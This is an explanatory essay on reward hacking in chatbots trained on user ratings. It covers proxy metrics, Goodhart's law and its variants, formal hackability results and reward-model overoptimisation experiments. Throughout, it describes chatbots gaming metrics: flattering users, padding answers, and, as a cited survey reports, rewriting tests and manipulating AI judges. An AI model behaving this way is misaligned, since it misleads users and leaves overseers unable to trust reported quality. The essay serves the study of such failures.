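# Why a metric that a chatbot is optimised for cannot detect its own gaming

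## Proxy metrics and the two jobs they are given

A proxy metric is a measurable stand-in for a quality that people want but cannot measure directly. Schools use test scores as a stand-in for learning, and chatbot companies use user ratings as a stand-in for the quality of replies. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Suppose a company collects a few million of these clicks, trains the next version of its chatbot to write replies that earn more thumbs-up, and then tries that version on a sample of users. The share of rated replies that get a thumbs-up rises from 70 per cent with the old version to 74 per cent with the new one, and the company concludes that the chatbot has improved.

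They may be right. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that solve their problems, so training for thumbs-up can produce more such replies. But users may also give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises a poor business plan or confidently gives a wrong answer, and training can produce more of those too. The thumbs-up rate would be 74 per cent in either case.

The thumbs-up rate is a proxy for true quality, which for a chatbot means whether a reply serves the user. For instance, someone who asks about the dose of a medicine should come away with the right dose. True quality cannot be measured directly from a conversation, so researchers who study the gap between it and the proxy use a second score in its place, such as grades from experts. That score is also a proxy, though they hope it is a better one.

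### From ratings to a new version

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI wants the signals to cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the resulting chatbot behaves.

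People cannot rate every response that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model to do it for them. A reward model is a model trained to predict human ratings, whose scores then train the chatbot. If raters mostly preferred travel advice in numbered lists, the reward model will tend to give numbered lists a high score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, set out the standard form. Raters see two replies to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one, and the reward model $r$ learns scores that reproduce their choices under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a preference depends on the difference between two scores:

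$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that raters should pick the first reply about 88 per cent of the time. (Thumbs data come one reply at a time, and there a reward model can simply predict the chance of a thumbs-up.) Reinforcement learning then looks for the chatbot $\pi$ that maximises

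$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the chatbot's replies. The second is a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from a reference version, usually the one it started from, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. True quality is not in the expression, so it has an influence only to the extent that $r$ tracks it.

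Developers can also raise the proxy score without further training. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they generate $n$ replies to a prompt, say sixteen, and show the user the one with the highest proxy score. Optimisation is any process that favours outputs or models with a higher score, so it includes best-of-$n$ sampling, reinforcement learning, and choosing the higher-scoring of two finished chatbots.

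That last kind of choice often rests on an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to two versions and compares a metric. A company might give 1 per cent of its users the new version for a week and compare their thumbs-up rate with everyone else's. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the new version happened to get friendlier users. The test can therefore establish that the new version caused a higher thumbs-up rate, but not how it did so. In its small A/B tests, OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of usage. Counts of use such as conversation length, messages sent or return visits are called engagement metrics. These are also ambiguous, because someone who needs ten messages to get what one good reply would have given looks highly engaged.

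Besides running A/B tests, OpenAI reviews the model on fixed sets of test questions, which it openly treats as a proxy for usefulness. It also runs safety evaluations and has experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. After release, staff watch early usage and internal signals, which again include user feedback.

### Target and check

The same clicks can be used at several stages of a chatbot's development and release, either as a target or as a check. A metric is a target when part of the process pushes it upwards, as a training reward or a rule for picking the winning version does. It is a check when people read it to find out whether the product is any good, as with a launch gate that blocks a release if the thumbs-up rate drops, or a chart that staff monitor afterwards. Either use is normal, but the question of gaming arises when one metric is both, because people are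 then judging the product by a number that the process was built to raise.

OpenAI says it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for both jobs. It added the data as an extra reward signal in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, and its A/B tests already included the data among their measures. This case is less clear-cut than the imaginary one above, because thumbs data was only one of several rewards and one of several A/B measures.

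A company can also turn a metric from a check into a target without training on it. An A/B test is mostly a check when the company builds one candidate and tests whether it passes. But suppose the company builds twenty candidates that are equally accurate and differ only in how much they flatter the user. If users reward flattery, the candidate with the best thumbs-up rate will be among the most flattering, and the company will ship it even though it trained none of them on thumbs-up ratings. This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, as when a chatbot says a novel is ready for publication because its author clearly hopes it is. A company that chooses release after release this way is using the thumbs-up rate as a target.

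Reward hacking, or gaming the metric, means raising the proxy in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. If raters are biased towards long answers, a chatbot that pads its replies will score higher without helping anyone. Wang and colleagues count both verbosity and sycophancy as common forms. Reward hacking requires no intent to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high score. If raters cannot tell padding from insight, padding will be strengthened as reliably as insight.

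In machine learning, using a metric as a target is part of the definition of learning. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) cites a textbook definition under which a program learns from experience if its performance, as measured by P, improves with that experience. A program can meet this definition even if P was not a sensible thing to improve.

### Where Goodhart's law comes from

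The general worry is older than chatbots, and its best-known source is monetary policy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, as when hospitals shorten the average stay by sending patients home too early. Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when central banks began to set targets for the stock of money in the hope of controlling inflation. In his professional memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank's statistical work of 1970 had found a fairly stable relation between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates. It held for both a narrow definition of money, M1, and a broad one, £M3, which the Bank came to prefer as its main indicator. The relation for £M3 broke down within a couple of years, while the one for M1 survived. Much the same happened in most developed countries between 1972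 and 1974, and the definition that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to guide policy.

Goodhart turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. In the usual wording, a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. That wording appears in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reproduces a first-person text, apparently by Goodhart. The memoir's version has no "tend to". The hedged wording is safer because, according to the blog post, the remark rested on limited observation and not on deeper analysis. Evidence from the early 1970s is also hard to interpret because there was an oil shock and a property boom, and Goodhart himself attributes much of the British breakdown to a change of regime that set banks competing for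 deposits. The contrast between measures is more telling. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper of 1986, reports a study across developed economies in which the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the others in each country. Measures in the same economy face the same oil shock, so the shock alone does not easily explain why the targeted one stood out.

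Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976; reprinted in a journal as Campbell, 2011), he wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the processes it was meant to monitor. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, and if that version contained the passage, it came before Goodhart's. Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, but some of it is good. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions surrounded the vote count and few surrounded the census. Campbell's explanation was that votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas census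 figures had until recently decided very little.

Campbell's clearest case comes from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the children the answers to items on the final test. The score was both the target, because it set the contractors' pay, and the check on what the children had learned. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

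The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *'Improving ratings'* (1997), where it appears, is about the spread of audit in British universities. Strathern was building on a similar formulation by Keith Hoskin, and one of her examples was the university examination, which separates students less well the more a good grade is expected. Her version is broader than Goodhart's because it covers any measure, and blunter because it leaves out his "tend to".

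### Validity that wears off

Nobody wanted the Texarkana test scores for their own sake, although the contractors argued that they had met the goal in their contract, which was better scores on that one test. The scores had low construct validity, which is the degree to which a metric measures what it is supposed to measure. A thumbs-up rate has less construct validity as a measure of helpfulness the more often people click because a reply pleased them rather than because it helped them.

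A metric's validity can change, so researchers cannot establish it once and then rely on it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains why. Suppose an early study finds that a score is valid for the systems that exist at the time. If developers then build new systems mainly to score well, the systems in the study no longer represent those in use, and the old relation between score and quality may no longer hold for the new ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the same argument about benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, and includes tuning a system to its raters' preferences among the things that weaken this relation. A study that found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to agree well with expert judgement, for a chatbot not trained on ratings, is therefore weak evidence about a successor that was trained on them.

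Checking whether a metric still tracks its goal requires another measure. Developers use a held-out measure neither to train a system nor to choose between versions of it. For example, a panel of doctors might grade a sample of health answers after all those decisions are final. A held-out measure can still share the optimised metric's errors. A user won over by flattery will probably give a high mark in a satisfaction survey, even if the survey played no part in training. An orthogonal measure has errors with different causes from those of the optimised metric. Running the code a chatbot has written is a fair example, because charming text around a broken program does not make it run.

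### What the claim is

Once developers have optimised a chatbot for a proxy metric, a rise in that metric does not by itself show whether the chatbot's true quality improved or it learned other ways to score higher, because either would produce the rise.

The claim is only about what someone can infer from the metric by itself. The metric might still settle the matter when combined with something else, such as the doctors' grades. It can also still be useful: OpenAI describes thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, high proxy scores go with real quality early in training, but they become unreliable when strong optimisation drives the chatbot towards kinds of reply that were rare in the reward model's training data.

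A metric can also rise without being gamed. All four extra points in the opening example could come from better answers. The harm done by heavy optimisation varies too. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and in particular on how likely very large gaps are.

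A fall in the metric is also informative. If the thumbs-up rate drops after months of trying to raise it, users like something less than they did, and the developers should look for the cause. It may be a bug, or the new version may have stopped flattering users about their business plans.

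## Why a rising score cannot separate improvement from gaming

Because users sometimes reward replies that did not help them and mark down replies that did, the thumbs-up rate can differ from the share of replies that served the user. Write $M$ for the metric, $V$ for true quality on the same scale, and $E$ for the error, which is the difference between them:

$$M = V + E$$

For a thumbs-up rate, $E$ is the share of rated replies with an undeserved thumbs-up minus the share with an undeserved thumbs-down. When a company replaces one version of a chatbot with another, the change in the metric is the sum of two other changes:

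$$\Delta M = \Delta V + \Delta E$$

This is true however users behave, because $E$ is by definition the difference between the metric and true quality. Wang and colleagues use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it the proxy gap.

The company sees only $\Delta M$. Take the imaginary company whose thumbs-up rate rose from 70 to 74 per cent. The four points could have come about in either of these ways:

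| Per 100 rated replies | Old version | New version, improved | New version, gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served the user ($V$) | 66 | 70 | 61 |
| Undeserved thumbs-up | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| Undeserved thumbs-down | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Thumbs-up ($M$) | 70 | 74 | 74 |

The improved version gives more good replies, and its users misjudge as many replies as before. Five fewer of the gamed version's replies in every hundred serve the user, but it flatters people, and they reward it for that. Many mixtures of the two would also produce a score of 74, such as one point of better quality and three of extra error. Real releases probably contain some of each, so the practical question is usually how much of a rise is real. The score alone is not enough to work that out, because it gives one equation with two unknowns, quality and error.

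A larger A/B test cannot separate improvement from gaming either. With 1,000 independent ratings in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about ±4 points, so a measured rise of 4 points might be luck. With 100,000 ratings in each group, the margin shrinks to about ±0.4 points, and the company can be confident that the thumbs-up rate really went up. But the larger sample reduces only the sampling error, the part of the result that depends on which users happened to be in the test. The undeserved ratings remain because the new users make the same mistakes as the old ones, so the company gets a very precise estimate of the sum $\Delta V + \Delta E$.

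### What fresh ratings can and cannot expose

A company that trains with a reward model has two separate things to worry about. Let $R$ be the score that the reward model gives a reply and $H$ the rating that real users would give it. The total error of the reward model then splits into two gaps:

$$R - V = (R - H) + (H - V)$$

The gap $R - H$ is the reward model's mistake about what people like. Suppose that, in the comparisons used to train it, replies that began by restating the question happened to win more often than not, although raters did not care about the restating. The reward model overfits to this accident and learns to favour restating. A chatbot trained on its scores then starts to restate every question. The reward model's score climbs, but when real users rate fresh replies in an A/B test, the thumbs-up rate stays the same, so the company can see that something has gone wrong.

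The gap $H - V$ is people's mistake about what serves them, and new ratings do not reveal it. If the raters who supplied the training data liked flattery, the users in the A/B test will probably like it too. The reward model then predicts the users' ratings correctly, so its score and their ratings rise together, which looks like confirmation that the chatbot has improved. The ratings have poor construct validity, and adding more raters of the same kind repeats the mistake. Wang and colleagues mention authoritative tone and tidy formatting as features that reliably won approval during training and that a chatbot can learn to supply.

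They argue that any such score compresses many things people care about into one number, so different behaviours must share a score. Their example is a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed evaluator marks equally. A user who cannot follow the mathematics is one such evaluator. Automatic checking helps with some of this, but a program that checks only the final answer still gives full marks to a chatbot that guessed the answer and made up the reasoning.

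An A/B test on thumbs-up ratings can therefore help detect overfitting to the reward model, but it cannot show whether users got better help or only liked the answers more. If the reward model's score rises and the thumbs-up rate does not, overfitting is the likely cause. If both rise, the company can largely rule overfitting out, at least until it has used the same kind of test to choose between many versions.

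### An example with three replies

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that can answer a certain prompt in only three ways. Each reply has a true quality, which is the probability that it is acceptable, and a proxy score. The proxy score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature that raters reward.

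| Reply | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

A user might ask a chatbot for comments on a business plan. Response A is a candid critique, response B is vague, and response C is effusive praise, which the chatbot rarely gives.

Before optimisation, the proxy looks good. It correctly scores A well above B, and those two make up 98 per cent of replies. Its correlation with quality is 0.88. A researcher who sampled a few dozen replies and compared their scores with expert grades would quite possibly see no examples of C, and would approve the proxy.

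Now suppose that the company uses best-of-$n$ sampling on the proxy score. The user sees C if at least one of the $n$ replies is C, which has probability $1 - 0.98^n$. The user sees B only if all of them are B, which has probability $0.49^n$, and sees A the rest of the time. The averages follow:

| $n$ | Chance of C | Mean proxy ($M$) | Mean quality ($V$) | Mean error ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
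| 1 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | −0.191 |
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 | −0.230 |
| 16 | 0.276 | 0.626 | 0.762 | −0.136 |
| 100 | 0.867 | 0.637 | 0.466 | +0.171 |

At first, selection mostly replaces B with A, which benefits the user. Quality is highest at $n = 4$. After that, few B replies remain, and selection mostly replaces A with C. From $n = 19$ onwards, the user would be better off without selection. The proxy rises throughout, so its column does not show where quality starts to fall.

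Gans himself works with reinforcement learning. The average score with a penalty for drift, as in the expression given earlier, is highest when each reply's probability is proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, the mean proxy is 0.613 and mean quality is 0.857. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.005 raises the mean proxy to 0.634 but reduces mean quality to 0.555. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of reply C approaches one and mean quality falls to 0.4.

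Chatbots of very different quality can also have the same proxy score. One that gave A six times out of seven and B otherwise would average 0.60 on the proxy and 0.86 on quality. One that gave C three times out of four and B otherwise would also average 0.60 on the proxy, but 0.45 on quality. In both cases, the proxy score would have risen from 0.552.

Gans chose these numbers to make a point, and the result is sensitive to them. If C scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, A would have the highest score, and heavier selection would raise quality towards 0.9 without ever lowering it. Under strong optimisation, the outcome depends on whether the reply with the highest proxy score is a good one, and an average correlation is little evidence of that. Someone who watched only the mean proxy score would see it rise from 0.55 in both cases, towards 0.62 in the harmless one and 0.64 in the harmful one. Gans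 also proves that if the reward exactly equals true quality, this kind of training can only help, so a perfect reward would also be expected to produce a rising score.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In the example, the problem came from one rare reply, but a proxy can diverge from its goal in other ways. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that the four often occur together.

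Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Whoever selects for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, so the winner is usually not as good as its score. Suppose that $V$ and $E$ are independent, that both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and that their variances are $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. The expected quality of a reply with score $m$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, m$$

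If both variances are 1, a reply that scores 3 points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. The highest-scoring of 16 replies has an expected score of about 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 100, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. The expected score is twice the expected quality, but the two rise together.

If this were the only variant, the claim that a rising score is ambiguous would need heavy qualification, because the score could be corrected. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the remedy as "just use Bayes!", which here means multiplying the score by the fraction above to get a fair estimate of quality. But the fraction depends on how much of the variation in scores is quality and how much is error. Scores with a variance of 2 might combine a quality variance of 1.9 with an error variance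 of 0.1, or the reverse. A score of 3 would mean an expected quality of 2.85 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, yet the scores would look exactly alike. The normal distribution is also an optimistic assumption, since it makes enormous errors very unlikely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that long-tailed errors, which are more often enormous, favour the harmful form of Goodhart's law.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post on an earlier version of this classification, questions whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law, since the original law does not seem to be about it. The objection seems fair, because the British relation between £M3 and the demand for money broke down, whereas a regressional error only makes a metric overstate the true result.

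Extremal Goodhart is closer to such a breakdown, because optimisation moves the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal does not hold. Suppose that the quality of a reply of $L$ hundred words is $6L - L^2$ points. Raters have seen only replies of up to 200 words, and in that range quality rises with length, from 0 points for an empty reply to 8 for a 200-word one. A reward model that fitted a straight line through this range would add 4 points for each extra hundred words, so it would predict 24 points for a 600-word reply whose true quality is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relation itself changes beyond some boundary, as when an anemometer reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional and extremal variants to interpolation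 and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Reply C is also an extremal case, since almost all the evidence for the proxy came from A and B.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a correlation without regard to what causes it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Optimising for its score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

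Manheim and Garrabrant would classify some of these cases differently. They keep the causal label for interventions, where someone changes the system, and use regressional or extremal for cases where someone only selects among existing replies, based on a mistaken belief about what causes what. Their clearest example of an intervention is a teacher who alters the grades, which changes the metric but not the learning. A chatbot company could do something similar by making the thumbs-up button twice the size of the thumbs-down button. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the metric depends on both the goal and a second cause that people ignore. If that second cause is flattery, this is the poor construct validity described above, and it may look like harmless noise until someone optimises for the metric.

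Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, which may not be true, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill them. In a chatbot company, a product team whose bonus depends on the thumbs-up rate might ask for ratings only after easy requests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also counts a chatbot that actively manipulates its proxy as an adversary, but describes the models of 2022 as unlikely to be capable of it. That assessment is now out of date, since Wang and colleagues, writing in 2026, list rewriting software tests and manipulating AI judges among the known forms of reward hacking. The category now includes both staff who seek bonuses and software that rewrites tests, which lends some support to the blog post's complaint that "adversarial" is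 too broad to be of much use.

A proxy can rise under all four variants, but quality rises in the normal model, stays the same in the answer-length example, and can collapse in an extremal case. Knowing which variant was at work would often help someone judge quality, but the chart of the metric does not show which it is.

### When a proxy can be hacked

It is natural to hope for a proxy that is imperfect but safe, one that leaves out some detail and still never rewards a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy can exist. They work with reward functions, which assign scores to actions, and with policies, which give the probability of each action in each situation. A chatbot is a policy whose actions are what it writes. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward that policy $\pi$ earns and $J_V(\pi)$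 its average true reward. The pair of reward functions is hackable if the available policies include two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_M(\pi) < J_M(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_V(\pi) > J_V(\pi')$$

A company could move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, see its metric rise and end up with a worse chatbot. If no pair of policies allows this, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each never reverses the true order. If the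 kitchen is worth 3 points, the same proxy ranks a clean attic and bedroom, truly worth 2.5, above a clean kitchen alone. A small change in what the owner wants can therefore make an unchanged proxy unsafe.

The robot either cleans a room or does not, but most learning systems can also adjust the probability of each action by small amounts. The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that every probability can move a little in any direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

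A simplified version of the argument shows why. If the proxy and true quality disagree about which policies are best or worst, they already rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If they agree on a best and a worst policy, we can rescale both measures so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose a chatbot then scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on quality. A system that tosses a fair coin before each conversation, using the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, averages 0.5 on both. The chatbot ranks above this system on the proxy but below it on quality, so the two measures are hackable. A suitably weighted coin produces opposite rankings whenever a chatbot's two scores differ, so the measures are unhackable only if the scores are equal for every chatbot. The full proof extends this to policies that cannot toss such a coin. Skalse and colleagues also show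 that hackability remains a problem even among policies that already do well on the proxy, or among those that are nearly deterministic.

The result is more favourable for a finite list of policies, such as twenty finished chatbots that a company is choosing among. If the policies do not all behave identically, then for any true reward there is a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. However, the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists. The proof constructs it by altering the true reward until two policies tie, so it does not help a company that does not know the true reward, and it does not show that thumbs-up ratings are such a proxy.

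Critics have a point that the definition is too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that it counts almost every proxy anyone could use as hackable, and argues that a good definition should apply only to reasonable proxies and set a threshold that true reward must fall below. Under the resulting definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy is hackable if it correlates with true reward under a reference policy but fully optimising it gives lower true reward than that policy did. Gans's example is hackable even under this more lenient definition, because the correlation is 0.88 and full optimisation lowers quality from 0.743 to 0.4.

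Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. Their definition counts a policy with a low proxy score and high true quality as a problem, even though a learning system may never find it. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and noted in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid it with some care. Their theorem shows that the metric can rise while quality falls for almost any imperfect proxy, but not how often this happens.

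### How far "cannot" holds

If gaming were rare, a rise could be good evidence of improvement, though not proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the rise would have been if the chatbot had not improved. Suppose a company thinks its new version has a 50 per cent chance of being better. If the metric was never a target, it might rise in 80 per cent of cases where the chatbot improved and in 20 per cent of cases where it did not. After seeing a rise, the company should then put the chance of improvement at 80 per cent. If the company optimised hard for the metric, it might rise 95 per cent of the time whether or not the chatbot improved. The chance of improvement after a rise would then still be 50 per cent.

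When optimisation is weaker, a rising metric still gives some evidence of improvement. If the metric rises in 95 per cent of real improvements and in 60 per cent of other cases, a rise moves the chance of improvement from 50 to about 61 per cent. So "cannot" is too strong for a lightly optimised metric, if the company can roughly estimate these percentages. It can do so only from past releases whose quality someone measured in another way.

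A formal result also supports weak optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an optimised system with a baseline, the best that a policy can do without any information about its surroundings or about what people want. They show that for any limit on how much information a proxy carries about people's true preferences, however tight, some proxy within that limit beats the baseline at some strength of optimisation. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It assumes that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and, roughly, that the equally promising baseline policies sometimes turn out to differ in value.

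The same paper has a much more pessimistic theorem about unlimited optimisation. Under its assumptions, a very capable system that fully optimises a proxy stays above a safety threshold only if the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The basic version makes the strong assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, though a second version relaxes this for groups of similar outcomes. The theorem is about catastrophes caused by highly capable systems, so it applies only loosely to a chatbot that pads its answers.

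Goldilocks' Law is also an existence result. It applies to some proxy and some strength of optimisation, not necessarily the ones a company has. In the three-reply example, the right amount of selection is $n = 4$, but a company would have to measure quality to find that out, because the proxy score is higher at $n = 16$ and higher still at $n = 100$.

Gaming is unlikely to explain a fall in the metric, because training pushes the metric up. But a fall is still the sum of two changes. If the company in the opening table moved from the gamed version to the improved one, and users also became stricter about slow replies, the thumbs-up rate might drop from 74 to 72 per cent while the share of replies that served the user rose from 61 to 70 per cent.

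A very large rise can reveal gaming. If the thumbs-up rate went from 70 to 97 per cent in a week, most engineers would suspect a fault, because they know how fast chatbots improve and how hard users' questions are. This knowledge is sometimes precise. Suppose experts have studied a sample of requests and found that 15 per cent have no satisfactory answer, for instance because the user left out something essential. True quality then cannot exceed 85 per cent, so at least 12 points of a 97 per cent thumbs-up rate must come from unsatisfactory answers.

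Knowing the maximum size of the error would help in a similar way. If a company could be sure that the thumbs-up rate was always within 5 points of true quality, the error could change by at most 10 points between versions, so any rise of more than 10 points would prove an improvement. To be sure of this, the company would have to compare ratings with a better measure of quality, and repeat the comparison on the new version because optimisation may have increased the error.

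## Laboratory experiments that measure true quality separately

Comparing a metric with a better measure of quality is much easier in a laboratory than in a live product, because researchers choose the task and can decide in advance what counts as a good reply. They train a chatbot to raise a proxy metric and record a second score for the same replies. The second score does not affect training, so researchers can use it as a held-out stand-in for true quality. They can then plot both scores against the amount of optimisation to see whether they diverge.

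The plot is informative only if the second score measures true quality well. Some researchers take that score from a large reward model, some use questions with known answers, and some use a language model to label harmful replies.

### A reward model in place of human raters

The founding experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They wanted to measure how far someone can optimise for a reward model before quality suffers. Human ratings were too expensive, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. So they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size), which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies and always labelled the one it scored higher as better.

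The researchers used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 chatbots for the proxy scores, using best-of-$n$ sampling in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, and scored the resulting replies with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

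As their measure of optimisation, Gao and colleagues took the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the optimised chatbot and the starting one, which is the quantity that the usual penalty for drift is based on. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting chatbot scores zero. The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ governs how quickly they wear off, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-$n$ curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the chatbot is no better than it was before optimisation. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

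For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence depends only on $n$ and is given by $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. It is about 1.8 for 16 replies, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to 60,000, so its fit over the larger range was a prediction. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which eventually grew roughly linearly with $d$ and kept growing after the gold score began to fall.

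As proxy reward models grew larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher, then declined more slowly. In the best-of-$n$ formula, halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ unchanged doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiment varied the amount of data but did not produce an explicit law for its effect.

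The size of the chatbot mattered less. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger chatbot gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for the smaller one, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. The researchers also found that the penalty for drift acted like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

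Regressional error of the kind described earlier would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not make it fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

Other researchers have found the same rise and fall with different methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers techniques that train a chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. Its gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's replies. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a parabola in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, but a parabola in $d$ did about as well, so the shape of the curve is better established than its exact equation.

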